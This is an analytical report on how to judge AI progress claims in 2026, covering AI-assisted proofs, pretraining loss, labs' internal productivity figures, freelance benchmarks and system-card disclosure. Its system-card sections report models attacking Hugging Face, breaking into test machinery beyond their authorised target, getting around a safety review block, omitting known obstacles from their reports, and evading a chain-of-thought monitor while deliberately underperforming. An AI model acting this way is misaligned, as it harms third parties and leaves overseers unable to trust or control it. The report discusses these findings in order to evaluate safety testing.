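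OpenAI's model disproved this weaker conjecture too. Some polyhedra have corners so far apart that no rule for choosing edges can make the simplex method fast from every starting corner. The other result shows that linear programming still has a strongly polynomial algorithm. This is an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps depends on the number of variables and constraints, but not on how many digits the numbers have.

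The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is a 57-page paper, and the proof assistant Lean has checked it. OpenAI credited an unnamed internal model. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that the company did not disclose the computing time, the instructions to the model, or how far its researchers had steered the work. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, accepted the result within days and wrote that many of the recent AI results were related to questions he had posed or studied.

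The year's most famous result came from Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, who announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the function encodes the primes, and that the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its predicted value.

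Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper. Written versions of the proof were more than 250,000 pages long. Experts couldn't follow the outline in his note, and one told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person". Without Lean, very few mathematicians would have taken the proof seriously.

Lean users checked Alpöge's proof in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's four questions. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge couldn't have adjusted it to suit his proof. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof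 of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

A second attempt at the problem, announced the same day, shows how much difference this makes. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that aimed to prove a more general form of the hypothesis. One expert had already spent months on the draft, but readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to Torres.

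Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* concludes that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required his expertise. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what a leading number theorist can do with Claude, but weaker evidence of what others could do with it.

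An earlier attempt fits that reading. In August, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to tackle the hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Better guidance may explain the later success, though Claude may also have improved by then.

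### How many problems did the models try?

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems on which mathematicians had made no real progress for at least a decade. Each solution had cost less than $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. Willison noticed that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without getting a solution.

The only success rate for those August results comes from a rumour. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, passed on a claim that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would mean it solved 2% of them. If the rumour is right and the failures cost as much as the successes, the total could have been as high as $1 million, or $100,000 per solved problem. That is far more than $2,000, though it would still be cheap for ten results of this kind.

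OpenAI disclosed more when it released a much larger collection on 6 October. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that it contained 722 manuscripts in 372 sets, and that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Counting every set as a success gives a rate of about 9%. However, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63% of the sets, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. Most of the rest were solutions to special cases.

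These rates are for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. A good mathematician would surely solve a far smaller share of them in a comparable time, though nobody knows what that share would be. The rates also depend heavily on the choice of problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had given a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. If the two figures count successes in the same way, the earlier list was most likely easier or more carefully selected, since the model is unlikely to have got worse.

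AGMAI published its recommendations a week before the October release, drawing on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. OpenAI said it had consulted the group and used its advice. The table compares some of the recommendations with what OpenAI released.

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Name the model | "Internal frontier model" |
| Publish the prompts | For ten proofs |
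| Publish a summary of the reasoning | For ten proofs |
| Give the time and cost of each result | One average for all results: about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 attempted in total |
| Provide Lean proofs as far as possible | Complete for 42% |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub |

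Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours of ChatGPT Pro costs between $100 and $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 sets. Leech and colleagues infer that at least one important result, the proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, needed much more computing, because OpenAI said that its usual procedure had not produced it.

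The missing Lean proofs matter because people can't quickly read 722 papers. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research mathematics. OpenAI warned in its repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

Customers can't buy the model behind the October results. OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it began training a new internal model on 28 August and that this model had solved more than 100 open problems by 21 September. Astra, which went on sale between those dates, is a different model. Someone who subscribed to ChatGPT after reading about the 372 results would have got a weaker model. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was working on releasing the stronger one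 responsibly. AGMAI would prefer companies not to test advanced problems on models that other mathematicians can't use at all.

A correct proof also doesn't show where its ideas came from. Before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, mathematicians were sharing rumours about the proof's origins. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Lean can't resolve such disputes because it checks only whether the steps are valid. A full record of the prompts and the model's reasoning would help outsiders judge them.

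### Tests with a fixed list of problems

Readers can work out a system's success rate if researchers choose the problems first and then report every result, rather than only the successes. Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues came close to this in 2025 when they tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

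First Proof, a project by research mathematicians, is stricter. The contributors choose problems from their own work that they have solved but whose solutions they haven't published. A model therefore can't look up the answer, and the organisers know that each problem has one.

OpenAI tried an internal model on all ten problems of the first round in February 2026. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. The attempt was also a weak test of whether the model could work independently, because people prompted it in ways that broke the rules during a "chaotic sprint", according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*.

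For the second round, the organisers tested the models themselves and had referees grade the answers. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported in June that the best model scored six out of ten. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) said it got "six or seven" basically right. The difference suggests that even experts may hesitate over whether a proof with a small gap counts as correct.

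A score of 60% on only ten problems has a 95% confidence interval from about 31% to 83%. The score is also out of date, because First Proof ran its test before OpenAI's October model existed. That model solved hundreds of problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve. Comparing the two models fairly would require a new batch of problems.

Epoch AI now has a fixed list of 68 Erdős problems, none of which had a known solution as of August 2026. It gives models an offline collection of mathematics papers and a computer algebra system, but no internet access. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training, so Epoch AI plans to remove any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare all the models on the rest.

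## Companies' internal measurements and evidence from real work

AI companies publish figures about their own training runs and staff. Outsiders can rarely check these figures, unlike published proofs or benchmark results for models they can buy, because only the company has the data. In 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, and Anthropic published estimates of how much of its work Claude does. Studies of programmers and freelance projects help to show how far such figures apply to finished work.

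### What pretraining loss measures

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. The result is a base model, which reinforcement learning and other later training turn into a product. Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in the test text, the tester takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities over all N tokens:

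loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports figures for 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. All were measured on the same held-out text from the company's own codebase. Private code is a sensible choice because it lowers the risk of contamination.

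The first column below comes from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other figures follow from the formula.

| Loss | What OpenAI associates with it | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 2.7 | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 0.76 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 2.1 | 47% |
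| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further "transformative capabilities", still to come | 2.0 | 50% to 51% |

Small differences in loss add up over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.76 is about three million (e^15) times as likely as GPT-4 to produce a typical 100-token passage of the test code word for word.

Outsiders can't repeat the measurement, because the code is private and OpenAI doesn't sell the base models. OpenAI plotted the losses against dates. Raschka would have liked to see them plotted against training compute, which would help show whether OpenAI had found better methods or just used more compute. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI acknowledges the amount of held-out text is small.

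Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits to loss and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He wrote that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. That disadvantage is some reason to believe the figures, although a company that hopes to sell shares also benefits from a chart of rapid progress.

### The sevenfold acceleration

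METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The calculation excludes an unnamed internal model. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the amount of computing and data, would suggest a slowdown instead. Cotra and colleagues call the change very striking, but they treat its meaning as an open question and discuss what further data would help.

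The ratio of seven depends heavily on where the slow period starts. At 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen by about 0.07 between late 2022 and early 2026, but it fell by 0.08 in just the few months between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If the first line had started at GPT-4, its slope might have been close to zero, and the ratio could have been almost any large number. It is safer to say that loss barely changed for almost three years and then fell quickly for about nine months.

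Why it fell is disputed. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. On this account, the model known internally as Spud, from about March 2026, combined two years of ordinary human research, and later models used computing power that OpenAI already had available. Greg Brockman had described Spud as two years of research coming together. gw considers this the default explanation and thinks METR should have included it.

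Loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 0.76 in the autumn of 2026, an average of roughly 0.04 a year. If OpenAI's research advanced steadily while its products lagged behind, as gw suggests, that average would be closer to the true pace of research, and it is only about a quarter of the recent pace. GPT-4.5 is some evidence for gw's view. Mowshowitz reports that this unusually large model from early 2025 scored about the same as GPT-5.5, so OpenAI could already reach that loss by building a bigger model. The decline should slow once products catch up with research if gw is right, and continue if AI is speeding up the research itself, but nine months of data are too few to tell which is happening.

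The measurement may also have changed. OpenAI switched tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old one splits a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4 has an average loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new one needs only 950 tokens, an equally good model would have the same total but a higher loss per token, 0.96. Unless OpenAI corrected for the change, its chart could understate progress in the slow period and exaggerate the acceleration afterwards. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible.

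### What loss leaves out

Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's o3 has a capability score of 149 and the older GPT-4o has 127, though their pretraining loss was roughly the same. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining, so Pachocki's chart can't show the main advance of 2024 and 2025, the arrival of reasoning models.

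Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight reasoning models using Epoch AI's capability index. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar for perplexity measured on code, web pages or other text. If the result also holds for the leading companies' models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially if companies had no other way left to improve their models.

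Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Loss falls over time on both companies' charts, but the levels aren't comparable, since different tokenizers and test texts give different numbers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that companies would use more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

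Loss is most useful for comparing a company's new base model with its previous ones. Nobody knows in advance what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, said that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

### How Anthropic estimated Claude's share of research

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The estimate appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that Anthropic would publish such measures regularly.

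Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate. Models can rate far more work than people could read, but they may give too much credit to other versions of themselves. They may also miss what people contributed in conversation or in their heads, because they can rate only what someone wrote down.

Even a modest error rate can matter when the true share is low. If the rater misses a fraction m of the work that Claude led and wrongly credits Claude with a fraction f of the rest, then

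measured share = true share × (1 − m) + (1 − true share) × f.

Suppose Claude led 20% of the work and people led the rest, and 10% of each group was credited to the wrong side. Claude's measured share would then be 26%, with 18% credited correctly and 8% credited wrongly. People would have led almost a third of the work credited to Claude.

Anthropic's February figure of under 1% limits how large this error could have been. People led nearly all the work then, so a rater that wrongly credited Claude with 10% of it would have produced a figure of about 10%. If the method stayed the same, most of the rise is probably real. But the error rate may have grown, because work in which Claude and a person both do a lot is harder to classify, and there was surely more of it by August.

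The word "led" also creates a threshold. If Claude's contribution to a typical project rose from 45% to 55%, many projects could switch from "led by a person" to "led by Claude" even though the work had changed only slightly. A jump from 1% to 26% therefore doesn't mean Claude became 26 times as useful.

People could measure these errors by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's answers. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

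### Ninety per cent of the code

Anthropic gave a higher figure in the documents it filed to sell shares to the public, where a false statement can have legal consequences. It reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) made a different claim in its headline, that 90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude. The company's code could include a great deal besides Claude, and the filing's figure leaves out everything engineers wrote before that month.

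The 90% and the 26% can both be true. An engineer can decide what to build, describe it to Claude, reject two attempts and accept the third. In that case, Claude has written all the code, but the engineer has led the work. The share of code measures who wrote it, not who had the idea, how much time anyone saved or whether the code was worth writing.

The volume of code is an even weaker guide to how much work engineers finish. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose that an engineer used to spend a share c of the time writing code, and that each finished piece of work still needs as much design, discussion and review as before. Even if writing code then took no time, the engineer could finish only 1/(1 − c) times as much work, or twice as much if c were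 one half. To finish 45 times as much, the engineer would have had to spend about 98% of the time writing code in 2024.

Most of the increase must therefore be extra code for each finished piece of work. Some of it may be valuable, such as tests or quick trials of ideas that nobody would have bothered to program before. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much, using an earlier Anthropic figure that contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this meant coding agents had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. Others at METR disagree with those assumptions.

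Employee surveys can also be unreliable. In a February risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its employees. METR (2026) reviewed the report and thought the survey results provided little evidence because of the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the survey. METR's earlier research had also found that people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

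Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions both Anthropic's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain and the conclusion Anthropic drew from it. Anthropic had written that AI progress would double only if the gain were about ten times larger, or about 40-fold. The author guesses that people working about five times as fast would be enough. If so, a fourfold gain would already accelerate progress dramatically, but the author doubts that the gain was real.

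### What METR found inside Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

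Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave only 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If that guess and the estimate of 1.9 are both right, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

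That is much less than a 45-fold increase in code might suggest, but would still be a large effect. It is also closer to the Redwood essay's reasoning than to Anthropic's, although Anthropic's models had improved in the meantime.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who saw it might not reach the same conclusion as METR.

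Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Despite these limits, METR's report is the best available check on Anthropic's figures, because METR had access to internal data and was free to say that information was missing.

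### More code, fewer releases

Researchers outside the AI companies have found the same gap between code and finished products. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed code changes, did double per developer, and the share that the firm later reverted didn't rise.

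The result is encouraging, since a large increase in bad code should have raised the share of pull requests that were reversed. But developers who have to double their number of pull requests can split one change into two, and a useless change may not be harmful enough to undo. If the share stays the same while pull requests double, the number of reversals that someone has to deal with also doubles.

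Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. At the upper end, programmers did more than twice as much coding for each release (2.8/1.3).

| Source | Activity | Something closer to the result |
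|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Code per engineer: over 45 times the 2024 level | Pace of model improvement: about 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests per developer: 2 times | Share reverted: no rise |
| Demirer, Musolff and Yang | Coding activity: up to 2.8 times | Releases: 1.3 times |

Both Anthropic's data and the study by Demirer and colleagues show activity rising much more than results, but the sizes aren't comparable. Anthropic counts the amount of code, while a pull request counts as one whether it changes three lines or 3,000. Anthropic's engineers also build the tool and can use versions that nobody else has. Better models depend on computing power and research ideas as well as code, so the 1.9 figure doesn't measure programmers' productivity.

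Extra code can be held up in review. In a March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. Counting passing tests or lines of code will therefore overestimate how much usable work an agent has done.

### Paid freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) avoids this problem by having people judge the finished work. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the whole deliverable. Human evaluators then compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The main score is the share of projects that pass.

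When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, which would be 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. With 240 projects, the standard error of Fable 5.2's score is about 3.2 points, so chance can't plausibly explain its lead over the other two, let alone the rise since 2025.

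The 41.3% is still a developer-reported score, because Anthropic published it to promote its own model. Who does the marking matters much more here than on a multiple-choice test, because evaluators have to decide what a client would accept. Readers therefore need to know whether the index's makers or Anthropic chose the evaluators, and whether the evaluators knew which model had done the work. The comparison with 2025 would be much stronger if the index's makers repeated the test with the same evaluators for every model.

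The index also leaves out projects that require discussion with the client. GPT-6.2 Astra's users complained most about long projects of that kind, so a score based on complete written briefs may overstate how well a model would do in an ordinary freelance job. However, the index gives no credit for a deliverable that a professional could fix in ten minutes, even though a freelancer who used the model and fixed its work might save days.

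That strictness makes the index hard to compare with Anthropic's research figure. Claude can lead a project at Anthropic while a person watches, corrects it and discards what fails, but on the Remote Labor Index nobody steps in before the client sees the result. A score of 41.3% means that someone who handed over similar projects without checking the work would get results below the professional's standard about six times out of ten.

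## System cards, outside testers and disclosure rules

A system card has much more room than a launch post to explain how a company ran each test. The one for GPT-6 Astra is more than 70 pages long. Companies write system cards mainly to report on safety, but the cards are often the best available source for the details behind a score.

### What a complete report would include

To judge or repeat a result, an outsider needs to know which version of the model was tested, in what harness, at what reasoning effort and with how many attempts. A complete report would also give the number of test items, the margin of error, any poor results and any later changes. The table compares this list with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

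| What a reader needs | Examples from the Astra card |
|---|---|
| Model version | Scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI launched |
| Harness and safeguards | OpenAI often states whether it switched safeguards off |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum effort for several alignment tests |
| Attempts | 1, 10 and 15 for a set of attacks by the security firm Gray Swan |
| Number of items | 1,810 attacks in the Gray Swan set, but no number for hallucinations |
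| Uncertainty | 95% confidence intervals for one group of tests, but none in the tables for health or workplace behaviour |
| Failures | Astra tried to get around a warning in 19% of runs of one test |
| Later changes | A dated log, but without the old scores |

The amount of detail varies a lot from test to test. OpenAI explains its scoring on HealthBench Professional well enough for a reader to check the arithmetic. It deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, because long answers can score higher without being more useful. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the deduction. Subtracting 3.5 points for length gives 64.7, the adjusted score OpenAI reports.

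The card gives much less detail about hallucinations. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Forlini that it has "barely any details" about the internal test whose score OpenAI changed twice after the launch, and that it omits even the number of items. The card's section on hallucinations describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors, but doesn't give the number of conversations either.

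Readers can sometimes work out part of what a company leaves out. One OpenAI test measures how often a model tries to get around Auto-review, a safety feature, after it blocks a risky command. Sol did so in 5% of runs and Astra in none. If Astra had only 20 runs, a model with Sol's 5% rate would still have had a 36% chance of a clean record (0.95^20). OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, but it reports that Sol exploited gaps in the test set-up in 0.3% of them. Sol must therefore have had at least 286 runs, because even one case in fewer runs would round to 0.4% or more. If Astra had as many, its true failure rate is probably below about 1%, because a model that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of 286 clean runs.

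In the card, OpenAI also qualifies one of the launch post's main safety claims. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in an incident involving very hard problems from a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI then built a test in which a model can cheat by breaking into the test's machinery instead of solving the problem. According to the launch post, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Sol's figure in the card is 55.4% at maximum effort, and a difference in effort may explain the gap. The card's more important caveat is that OpenAI planted only two such shortcuts in the test, so Astra's perfect record is limited evidence about other situations.

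OpenAI has changed the card several times since the launch. On 9 September it added more detail on the limitations of its alignment tests and removed a chart it thought was confusing. On 22 September it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had set up the test wrongly. OpenAI logged these changes with dates and reasons, unlike its unannounced changes to the launch post. But the log omits the earlier HealthBench scores and what was wrong with the set-up, so readers can't tell whether the same mistake could have affected other tests.

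### The GPT-6.2 card and OpenAI's capability index

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which includes a change log, on 17 November, the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In the card, OpenAI rates both models under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding which safeguards a model needs. According to the ratings quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level, one step lower, for biology and chemistry. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released that reached the High level for AI self-improvement.

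Four of the seven points in the card's opening summary describe something that got worse. Both models were more likely than the first Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, and they were easier to trick into unsafe answers until OpenAI adjusted their refusals. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at hiding its intentions from a program that monitored its chain of thought. The launch post opens with better results on demanding tasks and lower token use, so anyone who read only that opening would get a much more favourable impression.

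The card also includes OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, placed after the assessment of self-improvement. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the single scale for models tested on different benchmarks, relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts that

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

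where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

The numbers on this scale are arbitrary, since adding 20 to every C and every D doesn't change the predicted scores. Two organisations' indexes are therefore comparable only if they share enough models and tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, describes Anthropic's version, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. That version overlaps too little with Epoch AI's data for the two sets of scores to be directly comparable.

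OpenAI's version is likely to have the same problem if it relies heavily on private tests. It would then be a poor basis for comparing OpenAI's models with Anthropic's, but it could still be useful for tracking OpenAI's own models over time. OpenAI used it this way a day later in *Research acceleration* (2026), as one of three measures of research output, alongside lines of code and number of experiments.

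Epoch AI's public index is better for that purpose, although Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick some of the scores that go into it. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 on the index, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and Sol scores 162. On programming tests alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164, a difference that matters to many customers but that the overall score hides.

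### Why a weak test can suit a safety report

A company that tests a model for a launch post wants a high score, so it has good reason to find good tools and settings. When it tests for dangerous abilities, a low score is more convenient, because a high one may require expensive safeguards or a delayed release. Giving the model one attempt instead of ten would therefore help the company in a safety report, even though it would hurt the company in a launch post.

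*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives examples of weak testing. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it with several attempts per task and got about 0.72. Meta reported weak results on some hacking tests, but when other researchers repeated them with a better set-up, the score on one group of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was still right that its model wasn't dangerous at hacking, but its tests couldn't have established that.

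In another case, one Claude model scored 0.21 on a set of research tasks when Anthropic tested it, though METR had measured 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic's new model scored 0.24 in the company's own test, so the gap between testers was about ten times the gap between models. Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. These examples show that the problem could be large enough to change a conclusion. Stein-Perlman chose them because they looked bad, so they don't show how common the problem was.

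Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that the companies didn't explain how they drew conclusions from their test results. OpenAI reported that o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet concluded that the model was only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological weapons. It didn't explain what result would have put o3 over the threshold. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human performance. A reader of Stein-Perlman's essay replied that high thresholds may be sensible, since the tests required little long-term memory and a model could pass them without being much use in practice. That is reasonable, but a company that relies on this argument should make it in its report.

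OpenAI has since given some of its models the highest rating for cybersecurity, so it doesn't always play down danger. Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level for self-improvement. A frightening rating can also be good publicity, because it implies a powerful model. Still, such ratings oblige OpenAI to pay for more safeguards, which makes them more credible than a mere boast.

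A more recent problem is that a model may deliberately do badly on a test. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, when told to do this, could do so without its monitors detecting it. Astra also scored slightly lower than its predecessor on some biology tests. Mowshowitz worries that deliberate underperformance could affect such results, although he offers no evidence that it caused this drop. A low score on a dangerous-capability test now needs to come with some evidence that the model was trying to do well.

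### Reasons for leaving things out

Companies have some good reasons to withhold information. A detailed account of how a model succeeded at a biological task could help an attacker, and published test questions may end up in the training data of later models. Competitors can also learn from test results, which is the reason Anthropic gave for removing much of the evidence from METR's report on its research.

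These reasons don't explain the most common omissions. An attacker gains nothing, and a competitor very little, from learning that a hallucination test has 500 items rather than 5,000. The same is true of margins of error and, for a model already on sale, the effort setting. More likely causes are haste and the lack of any rule requiring the information. Methods change between releases for similar reasons. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, for example, Anthropic averaged the results of 25 trials for Claude Opus 4.6 and five for Opus 4.7.

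### Late reports in 2025

In 2025, two leading companies released models without a system card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March. It told journalists that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a short card on 16 April, which critics found thin, and a more detailed one on 28 April, when the public had been using the model for a month. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the promises on openness it had made at a 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

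xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company for publishing no safety results. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch, with results on dishonesty, refusals and knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. It also described filters against biological and chemical misuse.

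Both companies eventually published results, and both may well have tested before release, as they said. But when a card is late, people have to decide without it whether to use the model in the first weeks, and outsiders can't tell which tests the company had finished before launch. OpenAI said it wouldn't publish a card for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, because the model was not at the frontier.

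### Who tests with special access

Some outside organisations can test a model before its release, or test a version without the safeguards that apply to customers. They differ in how freely they can report what they find.

| Tester | Who chooses the tests | Who publishes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | AISI | AISI, and companies in their system cards | The British government |
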